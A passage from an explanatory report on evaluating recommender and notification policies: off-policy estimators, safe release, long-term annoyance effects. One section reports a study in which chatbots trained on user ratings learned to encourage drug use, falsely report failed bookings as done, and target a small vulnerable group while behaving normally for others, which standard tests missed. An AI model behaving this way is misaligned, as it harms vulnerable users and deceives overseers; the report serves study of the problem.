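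In the model, a user without friends is influenced by their own latest opinion instead of their friends' opinions. With weights of 0.5 on the original opinion, 0.3 on the latest one and 0.2 on the recommendation, a user who starts at 0 and clicks every recommendation at 1 will drift to about 0.29. A user who clicks less whenever the drift reaches 0.2 will eventually stop clicking and return to 0. In the full model, friends who keep clicking can still pass on the recommender's influence.

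This could weaken the incentive to tamper, because a policy loses clicks when users notice the change. But people would have to monitor their own opinions accurately, and a policy trained on long-term clicks might learn to keep each user's drift just below the level at which they react.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A policy can also learn to manipulate people to get better feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on its latest conversations.

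The simulated users had weaknesses that the researchers considered plausible for at least some people. Some wanted encouragement for a harmful habit and gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged them. Others asked for a flight booking and could not see that the booking tool had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The case that comes closest to profiting from a change in the user involved people who were undecided about doing something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, because those who went ahead enjoyed the experience and gave better ratings afterwards.

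In one set of experiments, only 2 per cent of the users seeking therapy-like advice would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not reveal that they were gullible. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. On a service with a million users seeking this kind of advice, 20,000 people would get harmful advice, while an average over all conversations would look nearly normal. The average effects in the YouTube and Facebook experiments could hide a small vulnerable group in the same way.

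The remedies helped only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by questioning the weather at their destination.

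Williams and colleagues optimised mostly over one or two exchanges, so their results show that a short horizon is little protection when the feedback itself is easy to influence. Extending the horizon to as many as ten exchanges did not clearly increase the harm. They attribute this to unstable training. Their results therefore don't show that longer horizons make manipulation worse.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the weaknesses that the model exploited. Real users might also give a thumbs-down when they discover that they have no flight. The researchers point to a separate study with human evaluators, in which training on feedback taught models to mislead people in lower-stakes tasks.

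Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the originals. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. Another language model could detect the more blatant behaviour in conversations like those used in training, but it sometimes missed the subtler kind. Only the company that trained the model would normally have those conversations, so outside testers could not easily repeat the check.

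## Estimating a new policy's effect from past logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how much return a new policy would earn, using data collected under another policy. A company can use it before showing the new policy to any user. A live test would also measure the return, but a bad policy would annoy users during the test.

### Why held-out accuracy is the wrong test

Engineers usually test a predictive model on data they kept out of training. For recommenders, they commonly use next-item prediction, hiding the next item in a user's history and checking whether the model ranks it near the top. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers from major conferences between 2017 and October 2022. Of the 24 papers on sequential recommendation with offline evaluations, 22 used next-item prediction.

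Next-item prediction measures how well a model predicts users' behavior, but an intervention is meant to change that behavior. *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (2019) distinguishes predicting which item a user will choose next from determining whether the system can get the user to choose a recommended item. If Ana opens LinkedIn every morning at eight, a model can predict that visit almost perfectly, but its accuracy doesn't show whether a notification at seven would lead to an extra visit or irritate her.

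Measuring accuracy against the log also favours policies that copy the old one. Suppose the old policy sent a notification at 90 per cent of decision points. A policy that always sends will match the log 90 per cent of the time, while one that waits at half of the decision points can match it at most 60 per cent of the time, even if waiting is better for everyone. Deffayet and colleagues cite experiments in which myopic recommenders matched or beat far-sighted ones on next-item prediction.

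A policy can also pass this test and then fail badly in use. If training overestimates the value of an action that is rare in the logs, the error spreads to the estimated values of the states that lead to it. The item the user chose may still rank second or third, so the policy scores well, but the live system would show the overestimated item first.

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) found that offline metrics can be a good proxy for online performance in controlled simulations. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that such proxies are not trustworthy, and that a company that cares about clicks on recommendations should estimate clicks from data on recommendations it has already shown. Even if accuracy tracks performance in some simulations, an engineer can't tell from the accuracy score whether it does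 so for a particular system.

In 2025, Ocejo and colleagues at LinkedIn built a sequence model that chooses between sending a push notification, showing a badge and staying silent. Given the returns that followed each logged choice, the model matched 96.7 per cent of those choices. This accuracy confirmed that the model had learned from its data, but LinkedIn ran week-long live tests on 2 per cent of users to find out whether it was better than the old policy.

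### Reweighting the histories

Importance sampling keeps every logged history but gives more weight to those that the new policy would have made more likely. Suppose the old policy chose 500 of 1,000 users at random and sent them a notification, and 150 of them visited. Of the 500 who got nothing, 100 visited. The new policy would send with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. Each user who got a notification therefore counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each of the others counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The estimated visit rate is

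(150 × 1.8 + 100 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 29 per cent

The new policy would achieve this if 30 per cent of people visit after a notification and 20 per cent visit without one.

For a sequence of decisions, let π(a|s) be the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The probability of a whole history is then

P(history) = P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

The expected return of the new policy is the sum, over all possible histories, of P_new(history) × R. Multiplying and dividing by P_old(history) turns this into

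sum over histories of P_old(history) × [P_new(history) / P_old(history)] × R

which is the average, over users who had the old policy, of R times the ratio in brackets. The terms for how users respond are the same in the top and bottom of that ratio, so they cancel. The method therefore needs no model of users' behaviour. Only the policies' own probabilities remain:

weight = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

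This formula multiplies a visit on Monday by the ratio for a decision on Friday, which can't have affected it. The per-step form leaves out the later ratios. If w_t is the product of the first t ratios, then

estimate = average over users of (w₁r₁ + γw₂r₂ + γ²w₃r₃ + …)

Both forms are unbiased, meaning their estimates would be right on average over many sets of logs. The per-step form varies less from one set to another, and Theocharous and colleagues used it for most of their work at Adobe.

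### What the logs must contain

Yuan and colleagues state two conditions for evaluating a policy this way. The system must correctly record the probability of each action when it acts, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action.

If nobody recorded the probabilities, engineers have to estimate them, and small errors multiply. If the true probability of sending was 0.5 and the estimate is 0.45, each ratio for a sent notification is 11 per cent too high. After ten sent notifications, the weight is 2.9 times its correct value.

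If the old policy never took some action, no weight can make up for the missing data. LinkedIn avoided this problem by having its system pick an action at random with probability ε (epsilon) and follow its existing policy otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the action the existing policy would not have chosen still has a 5 per cent chance of being taken.

The random choices in the logs also have to vary in the same way as the new policy's choices. *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue* (2024) describes an advertising system whose logs came from an experiment that gave each user one fixed adjustment to the system's bids. The researchers wanted a policy that changed the adjustment as a user tired of the adverts, but the logs contained no such changes. They therefore evaluated a version with fixed adjustments offline and tested the changing one live. The changing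 policy raised value by about 0.7 per cent and cut costs by about 1 per cent, in line with the offline estimate. The researchers could not have confirmed from the logs alone that the approximation would work.

This condition is becoming harder to meet as companies use language models to write their messages. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) points out that logs contain feedback only on messages that an earlier policy sent. The earlier policy could not have sent a newly written message, so engineers have to assume people will respond to it as they did to similar ones.

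### How quickly the evidence runs out

Even with perfect records, long sequences leave very little usable data. Suppose again that the old policy sends with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.9. The weight is multiplied by 1.8 at every notification and by 0.2 at every silence. A common measure of how much data remains is the effective sample size, which is the number of users divided by the average squared weight. The average squared ratio for one decision is

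0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

so for T decisions the average squared weight is 1.64^T.

| Decisions | Largest possible weight | What 100,000 users are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 61,000 users |
| 5 | 19 | 8,400 users |
| 10 | 357 | 710 users |
| 28 | 14 million | 0.1 users |

After ten decisions, about 98 of the 100,000 users will have received a notification every time. Those 98 carry about 35 per cent of the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on what a few of them happened to do.

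Twenty-eight decisions is only four a day for a week. Under the new policy, 69 per cent of users would get at least 25 notifications in that week, compared with one or two in 100,000 under the old policy. The logs therefore contain almost no examples of a week that would be ordinary under the new policy.

Small changes are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy sent with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the 100,000 users would still give an effective sample size of about 33,000 after 28 decisions. Importance sampling is therefore most useful for comparing similar policies and least useful for radical changes, which could do the most harm if the new policy is bad.

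### Lower bounds on performance

A manager deciding whether to release a policy may care less about the best estimate of its return than about how badly it could perform. A 95 per cent lower bound is calculated so that it exceeds the policy's true return in at most 5 per cent of possible sets of logs. Adobe's researchers compared three ways to calculate this bound.

Concentration inequalities make the fewest assumptions. They need the users to be independent of one another and the weighted returns to have known limits. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

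lower bound = average − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of users, δ (delta) is the accepted chance of error and b is the largest possible weighted return. The trouble is the size of b. In the ten-decision example, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, b is 357 and the margin for 100,000 users is about 1.4. The bound is then below zero, which everyone knew already.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) give an extreme example in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. They logged 100,000 attempts, each with 20 decisions, at a standard test problem in which a weak car has to get up a hill. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was more than a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the new policy's expected return. An inequality that also uses the variance of the data gave −129,703.

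They solved this by capping the weighted returns at about 100. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. This raised the bound to 0.154. They chose the cap using a twentieth of the data and calculated the bound from the rest, because using the same data for both would have invalidated the guarantee. This argument works only if returns can't be negative, so a company that penalises opt-outs must first rescale its returns so that the worst possible return is zero.

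Student's t-test gives a tighter bound by assuming that the average weighted return follows a bell curve:

lower bound = average − t × (standard deviation / √n)

With δ at 5 per cent and many users, t is about 1.64. The assumption is reasonable when there are many users and none has much influence, but importance weights often give a few users most of the influence.

The bootstrap draws many new samples from the logged users, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies between them. It assumes the logged users represent the full range of possible users. A type of history too rare to appear in the logs can't appear in the new samples either.

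Theocharous and colleagues tested all three methods on artificial data with a long upper tail, allowing a 5 per cent chance of error. The concentration inequality produced no errors in 100,000 trials, so its bounds were lower than necessary. The t-test's error rate was below 5 per cent with small samples and approached 5 per cent with larger ones. The bootstrap's stayed near 5 per cent throughout. They call the concentration inequality "safe" and the other two "semi-safe". *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) explains that people accept the weaker guarantee because exact bounds can require prohibitive amounts of data.

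### The bank offers

Adobe's researchers used these bounds to compare myopic and far-sighted policies on the websites of two banks, where each visitor saw one offer per visit and a click earned a reward of 1.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 7 | 12 |
| Visits | about 200,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Visits with random offers | about 20,000 | 250,000 |

The site assigned each visitor on their first visit to either random offers or the bank's existing targeting for the rest of the campaign. The researchers trained on the targeted visits and kept the random ones for validation and testing, because they knew the probability of every random offer.

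The myopic policy predicted the chance of an immediate click. The far-sighted policy used fitted Q iteration with γ = 0.9. Its quality went up and down between training passes, so after each pass the researchers used the validation data to calculate a lower bound on its quality, and they kept the version with the highest bound.

At both banks, the myopic policy had a higher click-through rate, while the far-sighted policy had a higher lifetime value, defined here as the discounted number of clicks per visitor. These results are estimates from logs, not from live tests.

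Importance sampling worked here partly because only about 5 per cent of visits were return visits. Most histories contained a single decision, so the weights stayed small. Having so few return visits also limited how much the far-sighted policy could gain, because it can only do better than a myopic policy with people who come back.

Both policies also chose a random offer 10 per cent of the time. At the first bank, this gave a favoured offer a weight of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and the 20,000 random visits an effective sample size of about 3,500. More randomness would have made the estimates more precise, but the policies being evaluated would have been worse because they would have been closer to picking offers at random. If a bank removed the randomness before release, it would be releasing a policy it had never evaluated.

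### LinkedIn's notification study

Yuan and colleagues had a harder problem, because LinkedIn's system decided every few hours whether to notify each user. In 2022 they compared three ways of weighting the logs.

| Method | What the weight includes | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action trajectory | The ratios for all decisions so far | Lowest | Highest |
| State-marginalised | The ratio for this decision, and how much more often the new policy puts users in this state | Between the other two | Between the other two |
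| One-step | The ratio for this decision only | Highest | Lowest |

The one-step method assumes that users would be in the same states under both policies. This is a serious problem for notifications, because a policy that sends more will leave more people with a pile of unread messages, and the estimate would not include that effect.

The state-marginalised method accounts for how the new policy would change the states users are in. If 10 per cent of users had received five notifications in the past day under the old policy, and 20 per cent would have under the new one, rewards from users in that state count double, whatever order the notifications came in. The method estimates the share of users in each state one decision at a time, using the weights from the previous decision to estimate the shares at the next. Its variance grows with the cube of the number of decisions, whereas that of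 the action-trajectory method grows exponentially.

However, it needs enough users in every state, and LinkedIn's states had many features. The researchers dropped features that notifications can't change, such as a user's language, and grouped the values of the others into bins. More bins reduce the bias but leave fewer users in each.

To see which method worked best, they built a simulator in which they could measure each policy's true return. New notifications arrived at random, at rates that depended on the day and hour. Every four hours the policy chose whether to send one, and the simulated user visited with a probability that depended on the user's activity level and number of unseen notifications. The researchers trained 128 policies on the same simulated logs, varying only technical settings such as learning rate and network size.

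Only 38 of the 128 policies earned more than the policy that had produced the logs, so training one policy and releasing it would have made things worse about 70 per cent of the time. The state-marginalised method gave the best balance of bias and variance across the 128 policies, so LinkedIn used it on real data.

The researchers collected a week of logs from a small share of LinkedIn users, with some random choices added. They trained policies with different settings and picked the one with the best offline estimate. They then compared it with LinkedIn's existing uplift rule in a week-long live test.

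| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions | +0.30% |
| Notifications | −3.49% |
| Click-through rate | +4.53% |
| Unfollows of notifications | −4.37% |

All four changes were statistically significant. Getting more sessions from fewer notifications is an improvement, at least for LinkedIn. The fall in unfollows is less impressive, because users had fewer notifications to unfollow, and unfollows per notification fell by only about 0.9 per cent. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes in clicks and unfollows mainly to the lower volume of notifications.

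The live test shows that offline selection found a good policy once, but not how accurate the estimates were. Measuring their accuracy would require also releasing some of the policies that scored badly. The method did save time, because tuning the uplift rule's threshold live had taken one to three weeks for each new model.

Picking the highest of many estimates also tends to overstate the chosen policy's value. If 128 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent errors, the highest estimate would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. Theocharous and colleagues guard against this by testing a single chosen policy on data they didn't use to choose it.

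### Combining a model with the weights

The direct method fits a model of how users respond and uses that model, instead of importance weights, to predict the new policy's return. The predictions vary little from one set of logs to the next, but they can be consistently wrong.

Doubly robust estimators start with the model's prediction and use the weights only to correct its errors. For one decision,

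estimate = average of [prediction under the new policy + weight × (actual reward − predicted reward)]

In the example of 1,000 users, suppose the model estimates the chance of a visit after a notification at 28 per cent, when the true chance is 30, and correctly estimates the chance without one at 20. The direct method gives 0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × 20 = 27.2 per cent. The correction applies to the half of users who got a notification and equals 0.5 × 1.8 × 2 = 1.8 points, which raises the estimate to the correct 29 per cent.

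The estimate is right on average if either the model or the recorded probabilities are right. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the method to sequences of decisions. There it works backwards from the last decision:

estimate from step t = V(s_t) + ratio at t × [r_t + γ × (estimate from step t + 1) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

Q is the model's prediction for the action taken, and V is its average prediction over the actions the new policy might take. If the model is good, the ratios multiply only small errors. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill developed a further version whose mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of existing methods. Over a long enough sequence, though, the product of ratios will still magnify the model's errors.

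The direct method's estimates can look precise and still be wrong, so a company that chooses the method with the narrowest interval may be misled. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, tested the direct method on public click logs from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, where they knew that the true click rate of the policy they were evaluating was 0.420 per cent. The direct method's 95 per cent interval ran from 0.438 to 0.474 per cent, which excluded the true rate. The intervals from importance sampling and doubly robust estimation included the true rate but were about 20 times as wide.

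### Three estimates of one recommender

The 2026 paper *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* applied these methods to a public set of five billion interactions with a music service. The reward for each track was up to 0.1, depending on the share the user listened to, plus 1 if the user liked it. The logs did not include the old policy's probabilities, so the researchers trained a model to estimate them.

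They also used importance weights in training. Earlier work corrected each step with the ratio for one decision. The new method multiplies the ratios for up to ten decisions, starting with the current one, and caps the result at 0.5. Using ten ratios instead of one raised the doubly robust estimate from 0.625 to 0.631. Increasing the number to 15 lowered the estimate slightly, probably because the extra ratios added more noise than information.

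The table shows the estimated return per session. The old policy's actual return in the test data was 0.586.

| Recommender | Importance sampling | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict the next track | 1.307 | 0.528 | 0.605 |
| Trained to predict tracks that users like or finish | 1.332 | 0.538 | 0.618 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.468 | 0.540 | 0.631 |

The three methods rank the policies in the same order, but their estimates differ widely. Importance sampling puts the reinforcement-learning recommender's return 151 per cent above the old policy's actual return, the doubly robust estimate puts it 8 per cent above, and the direct method puts it 8 per cent below. The researchers attribute the very high figures from importance sampling to capped weights and errors in the estimated probabilities.

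The lead of reinforcement learning over the next best recommender also varies, from 10 per cent with importance sampling to 2 per cent with the doubly robust estimate and 0.2 per cent with the direct method. Deffayet and colleagues had warned that if the same estimated probabilities are used in training and evaluation, the policy can learn to exploit their errors, and the errors then appear as improvement in the evaluation. This may explain the variation, since the direct method, which gives the smallest lead, is the only one that doesn't use the probabilities.

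A similar problem affects another experiment in the paper. Before each recommendation, the system used its model of user feedback to simulate several possible futures, then recommended the first track from the best one. Predicted returns rose as it simulated more futures, but the same model was used to choose the track and score the result. The researchers acknowledge that this is not independent evidence of better recommendations, and that offline evaluation can't fully replace a live test.

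Companies mostly use these estimates to decide which policies to test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that Facebook's Horizon platform automatically runs a set of estimators on the logs, and the results determine which policies get a live test.

### Simulated users

A simulator can run a new policy for any length of time, so it avoids exploding weights, but its results depend on how the simulated users behave. LinkedIn's researchers limited this risk by using their simulator only to compare evaluation methods, not to train the policy they released. Deffayet and colleagues similarly see simulators as mainly useful for finding out how a recommender reacts under stated assumptions about users.

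Researchers now also use language models to simulate users. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), a model uses a user's past items and feedback to predict which of two recommenders' lists the user would prefer. This is meant to discard weak candidates before a live experiment, not to replace the experiment. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) gives simulated users a realistic daily routine and reports that this brings their choices closer to those of real people. It compares those choices with past live tests of food recommendations, though the simulated users can't see details that affect real decisions, such as pictures of the food.

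*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), the most thorough comparison of simulated users with real people, had 451 people and 31 language-model simulators work through the same 165 tasks with AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback. The tasks did not involve notifications, but the same faults would be especially damaging there, because a simulated user who never gets annoyed would make almost any intervention look better than not intervening.

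Simulated users often have one trait for what they like and another for how long they browse. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) shows that the browsing trait also affects what a simulated user appears to like. This distorts evaluations based on satisfaction, since a very active user could be scored as a very satisfied one.

### Good estimates of the wrong reward

An accurate estimate of a policy's return is little use if raising the reward lowers the outcome that matters. Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, present a case study of a push-notification system that chose between five messages. The company cared about conversions over the next 30 days but trained the system on a signal that arrived the same day. Users with a stronger signal were more likely to convert, but messages that produced a stronger signal on average tended to produce fewer conversions,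 with a correlation of about −0.8.

Taps can predict bookings even when choosing messages to maximise taps reduces bookings. Suppose 10 per cent of people sent a sensational message tap it and 1 per cent of those sent it book, while a plain message gets taps from 5 per cent of recipients and bookings from 2 per cent. Everyone who books has tapped, so tapping predicts booking. But a policy trained on taps will choose the sensational message and get half as many bookings as the plain one would. Off-policy evaluation with taps as the reward would rate this policy a success.

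The correlation at Thumbtack is based on only five messages, so it is a warning sign rather than firm evidence. Lee and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data, where optimising the signal made the true outcome half as high as under random choice.

Lee and colleagues also show that a comparison with random messages can make a policy look better than it is. In artificial data where every user responded best to the same message, a personalised policy still beat random choice by 11.6 per cent because it had learned which message was best. It did no better than sending that message to everyone. When Thumbtack later released a policy trained on a reward that had passed these checks, the overall business result did not improve. They attribute this to the messages being too similar in the group of users that produced most conversions.

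### What logs cannot show

Estimates from logs cover only the period logged. LinkedIn trained and tested its policy on single weeks, which Yuan and colleagues list as a limitation. If a policy wears out people's patience over three months, a week of data will show the extra visits but very little of the harm. Engineers can add a prediction of later behaviour, but then the result depends on that prediction rather than on the weights.

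Systems also record silence poorly, and Twitter's did not log it at all. Adding random choices at each decision point solves only part of this problem. If a system stays silent half the time at random, the chance that a user gets nothing for 28 decisions in a row is about one in 268 million. A company could use the logs to estimate the effect of skipping one notification, but not of leaving someone alone for a week. To learn that, it would have to pick some users at random and send them nothing all week.

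The logs used to evaluate a new policy don't include people who have already switched notifications off, perhaps because of the old policy. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* notes that users who allow notifications are more engaged than the marginal users whom platforms most want to influence.

Off-policy evaluation can estimate only outcomes that were measured, so logs that contain only visits and clicks can yield estimates only of visits and clicks. A company could ask a random sample of users whether they were glad of the week's notifications and treat the answers as a reward. But at a typical response rate of 2 per cent, a survey of 100,000 users would produce 2,000 answers, which the weighting in the ten-decision example above would reduce to the equivalent of about 14.

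## Releasing the system and checking for harm over time

Companies can tell from logs that a new policy is worth trying, but not how months of use will affect people. They therefore tend to release it in stages, for example to 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then everyone, and return to the old policy if something goes wrong.

A small first stage exposes few people to a bad policy, but it will miss all except the largest harms. Suppose 0.5 per cent of users switch notifications off in a normal week. A week-long test with 100,000 users on each policy has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of about 18 per cent in that rate. With a million users on each policy, it has the same chance of detecting a rise of about 6 per cent.

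### Releasing only what passes a test

Theocharous and colleagues summarise safe policy improvement, a four-step procedure for deciding from logs whether to release a new policy. The company sets the lowest return it will accept, usually an estimate of the old policy's return, and the chance of error it will tolerate, such as 5 per cent.

1. Put a fifth of the logged users in a training set and the rest in a test set.
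2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Use the test set, once, to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's return.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at least the minimum. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

Suppose the old policy brings 2.00 visits per user a week and the candidate is estimated to bring 2.06. If the standard error is 0.02, the 95 per cent lower bound is about 2.03, so the company releases the candidate. If the standard error is 0.05, the bound is about 1.98, so the company keeps the old policy, even though the candidate is probably better.

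In step 2, the search looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those it expects to pass the test. When there are few users in the training set, it tends to find policies that fit accidents in the data and then fail. The remedy is to search only among mixtures of the old policy and a new one:

probability of an action = α × new policy's probability + (1 − α) × old policy's probability

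If α is 0.5 and the old policy sends a notification with probability 0.4, the mixture can send one with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. α is chosen by testing different values on held-out parts of the training set. A low α also makes the release more gradual, because each update can change users' treatment only a little.

### How extra tests break the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the company tests one candidate policy. If it tests two bad policies on the same data and releases whichever passes, its chance of releasing a bad policy can rise from 5 per cent to 10. With 20 bad policies and independent errors, the chance is 64 per cent. An engineer who adjusts a failed policy and tests it again on the same users creates the same problem.

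The risk of releasing a bad policy also adds up over regular updates. Theocharous and colleagues describe a version of the procedure that repeatedly collects new data and proposes a policy. Its 5 per cent limit on the chance of error applies to each update, so the chance of at least one bad release over k updates can be as high as k × 5 per cent. After 20 updates this upper bound reaches 100 per cent and no longer guarantees anything. A company that updates weekly could keep the yearly chance near 5 per cent by allowing only a 0.1 per cent chance of error per update. But this would almost double the margin subtracted from the estimate, and more good policies would fail the test.

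More than 5 per cent of released policies may be bad, even if each candidate is tested only once. In LinkedIn's simulation, 90 of 128 trained policies did no better than the old one. If 5 per cent of those 90 passed the test by luck, and half of the 38 better ones also passed, about one in five released policies would be no better than the old one.

The researchers tested the repeated procedure on a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. The system chose between two classes of advert on each of up to 20 visits. The bootstrap version could guarantee improvement with as few as 50 user histories, while the version with the strictest bounds needed the most. But random choices led to a click only about 0.38 per cent of the time. At that rate, 50 histories would contain about four clicks, so the guarantee would depend heavily on the bootstrap's assumption that the logged users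 are representative.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The procedure protects only the expected return. If the reward is an opened notification, a policy that sends twice as many notifications could easily pass even if it made more people opt out. A company can add requirements, such as an upper limit on opt-outs, and release a policy only if it passes every test. Unlike testing more candidates, adding requirements does not increase the chance of releasing a policy that breaks one of the limits, because that policy would still have to pass the test for that limit.

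The expected return is also an average over users, so the company would need a separate limit to protect minors or people with poor self-control, and enough data on them to test it.

Another assumption is that future users will respond as past users did. Theocharous and colleagues evaluated a policy on about 300,000 new user histories from a hotel and entertainment company. The policy's estimated click rate fell from about 10 per cent to nearly zero over several days, then recovered. A guarantee about the average over the whole period would have given little assurance about any particular day.

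They then tried to forecast the policy's next result from the trend in earlier ones. This reduced the typical error from 0.036 to 0.025 on the hotel data and made no difference on data from a bank, where they found no clear drift. But they note that a high-confidence guarantee is infeasible without some limit on how the world can change. The live system therefore needs checking for as long as it runs.

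### Why short tests mislead about annoyance

An A/B test gives two randomly chosen groups different versions of a product and compares the results. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) point out in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the effect measured during such a test may not predict the effect once users have changed their behaviour in response to the product.

Suppose that showing more adverts immediately raises clicks by 5 per cent, but users slowly learn to ignore them, until each advert gets 8 per cent fewer clicks than it would have. If the learning follows a common curve, clicks after t days, relative to the old policy, are

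1.05 × [1 − 0.08 × (1 − e^(−t/60))]

| Days since the change | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| 0 | +5.0% |
| 14 | +3.3% |
| 54 | 0 |
| 180 | −3.0% |
| Eventually | −3.4% |

A two-week test would favour a change that loses clicks in the long run. The same can happen with notifications, because people may open the extra ones at first but later ignore all of them.

Google called this learning ads blindness, and its opposite ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the researchers measured both on Google's search results page. In one method, they show two groups different adverts for a long period and then show both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what people learned earlier, but people start to unlearn it while the researchers are measuring.

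Another method avoids this by adding a group whose members change every day. Each day, these people see the extra adverts for the first time, while the long-term group has seen them for months. Both groups see the same pages, so a difference between them again measures learning, and the experiment can continue. Hohnhold and colleagues expected much of the methodology to work for other slow changes, such as how often people visit a website.

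Google found that it could earn more by showing fewer adverts. In *Focus on the Long-term*, the blogger glinden (2022) explains that a company showing more adverts has to use worse ones, so people look at them less, click less and come back less often. According to glinden, Google cut advertising on mobile devices by 50 per cent as a result. The change was in the interest of both users and the company, but only an experiment long enough to capture how users learned to respond to adverts could show this.

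### Longer experiments on adverts and notifications

The music service Pandora ran one of the longest experiments on annoyance, described in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018). For 21 months, Pandora divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups with different amounts of advertising. The more adverts people heard per hour, the less they listened. The effect was about three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found.

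More advertising also led more people to pay for Pandora's version without adverts. A company that counted only revenue could treat annoyance as useful, since some people pay to make it stop. A policy trained on lifetime value might learn to annoy people into subscribing, and the problem would not show up in its return.

Facebook's analysts reported in 2022 that notifications can also have opposite effects in the short and long run. People who received only a few selected notifications used the app less at first, but this drop shrank over the following months. After about a year, sending fewer notifications had increased use of the app.

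This casts some doubt on Twitter's decision to reject the policies that sent the fewest notifications. Twitter made that decision partly because daily users fell during a 33-day test, but if its users recovered as slowly as Facebook's, that fall might have reversed after the test ended.

Smaller services face the same question with much less data. The writer Gwern switched adverts on and off on a personal website, in randomly ordered two-day blocks, for 288 days in 2017. After a correction for a flaw in the randomisation, the estimated loss of traffic was 9.7 per cent. Gwern had calculated that the adverts would not be worth having if the loss was above about 3 per cent. The test could have understated the harm because it compared days instead of people. A reader who left in annoyance and stayed away for a month would also be missing on advert-free days.

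Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to track how LinkedIn members' behaviour changed over time under different ad densities (*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*). They write that engagement and revenue often conflict, so LinkedIn needed to know the long-run effects to decide how to mix adverts with other posts.

### Holdout groups

Big platforms change constantly, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one change in a long test. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and excludes a holdout group from all of them. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the combined long-term effect of the changes.

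A holdout can reveal harm that no single test would. Suppose a company releases 50 changes in a year, and each raises opt-outs by 0.2 per cent, which is far too little to detect even with a million users in each group. Together the changes raise opt-outs by about 10.5 per cent, which a holdout group of a million would probably reveal.

For a system that decides when to intervene, the most informative holdout is a group that never receives an intervention. Comparing this group with other users shows how the whole programme of notifications or offers affects people.

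The Facebook study used a holdout of people who had seen no adverts for years. Collis and colleagues asked about 53,000 users, with and without adverts, how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook. The two groups gave similar answers, with no statistically significant difference. Adverts may bother Facebook's users less than the Pandora result suggests, or they may bring benefits that offset the annoyance. But the study recruited current users, so it would have missed anyone who had left because of the adverts.

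A holdout is much harder to justify when the company is withholding a protection. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, about a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

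We can't tell from one case whether those changes would have made a difference. But a company needs a reason to withhold a safety measure from a tenth of its users when a platform of TikTok's size could learn a great deal from a much smaller group. It could also exclude minors and anyone already watching such videos from that group, and end the test as soon as the measure appeared to work.

### Predicting the long run from early signs

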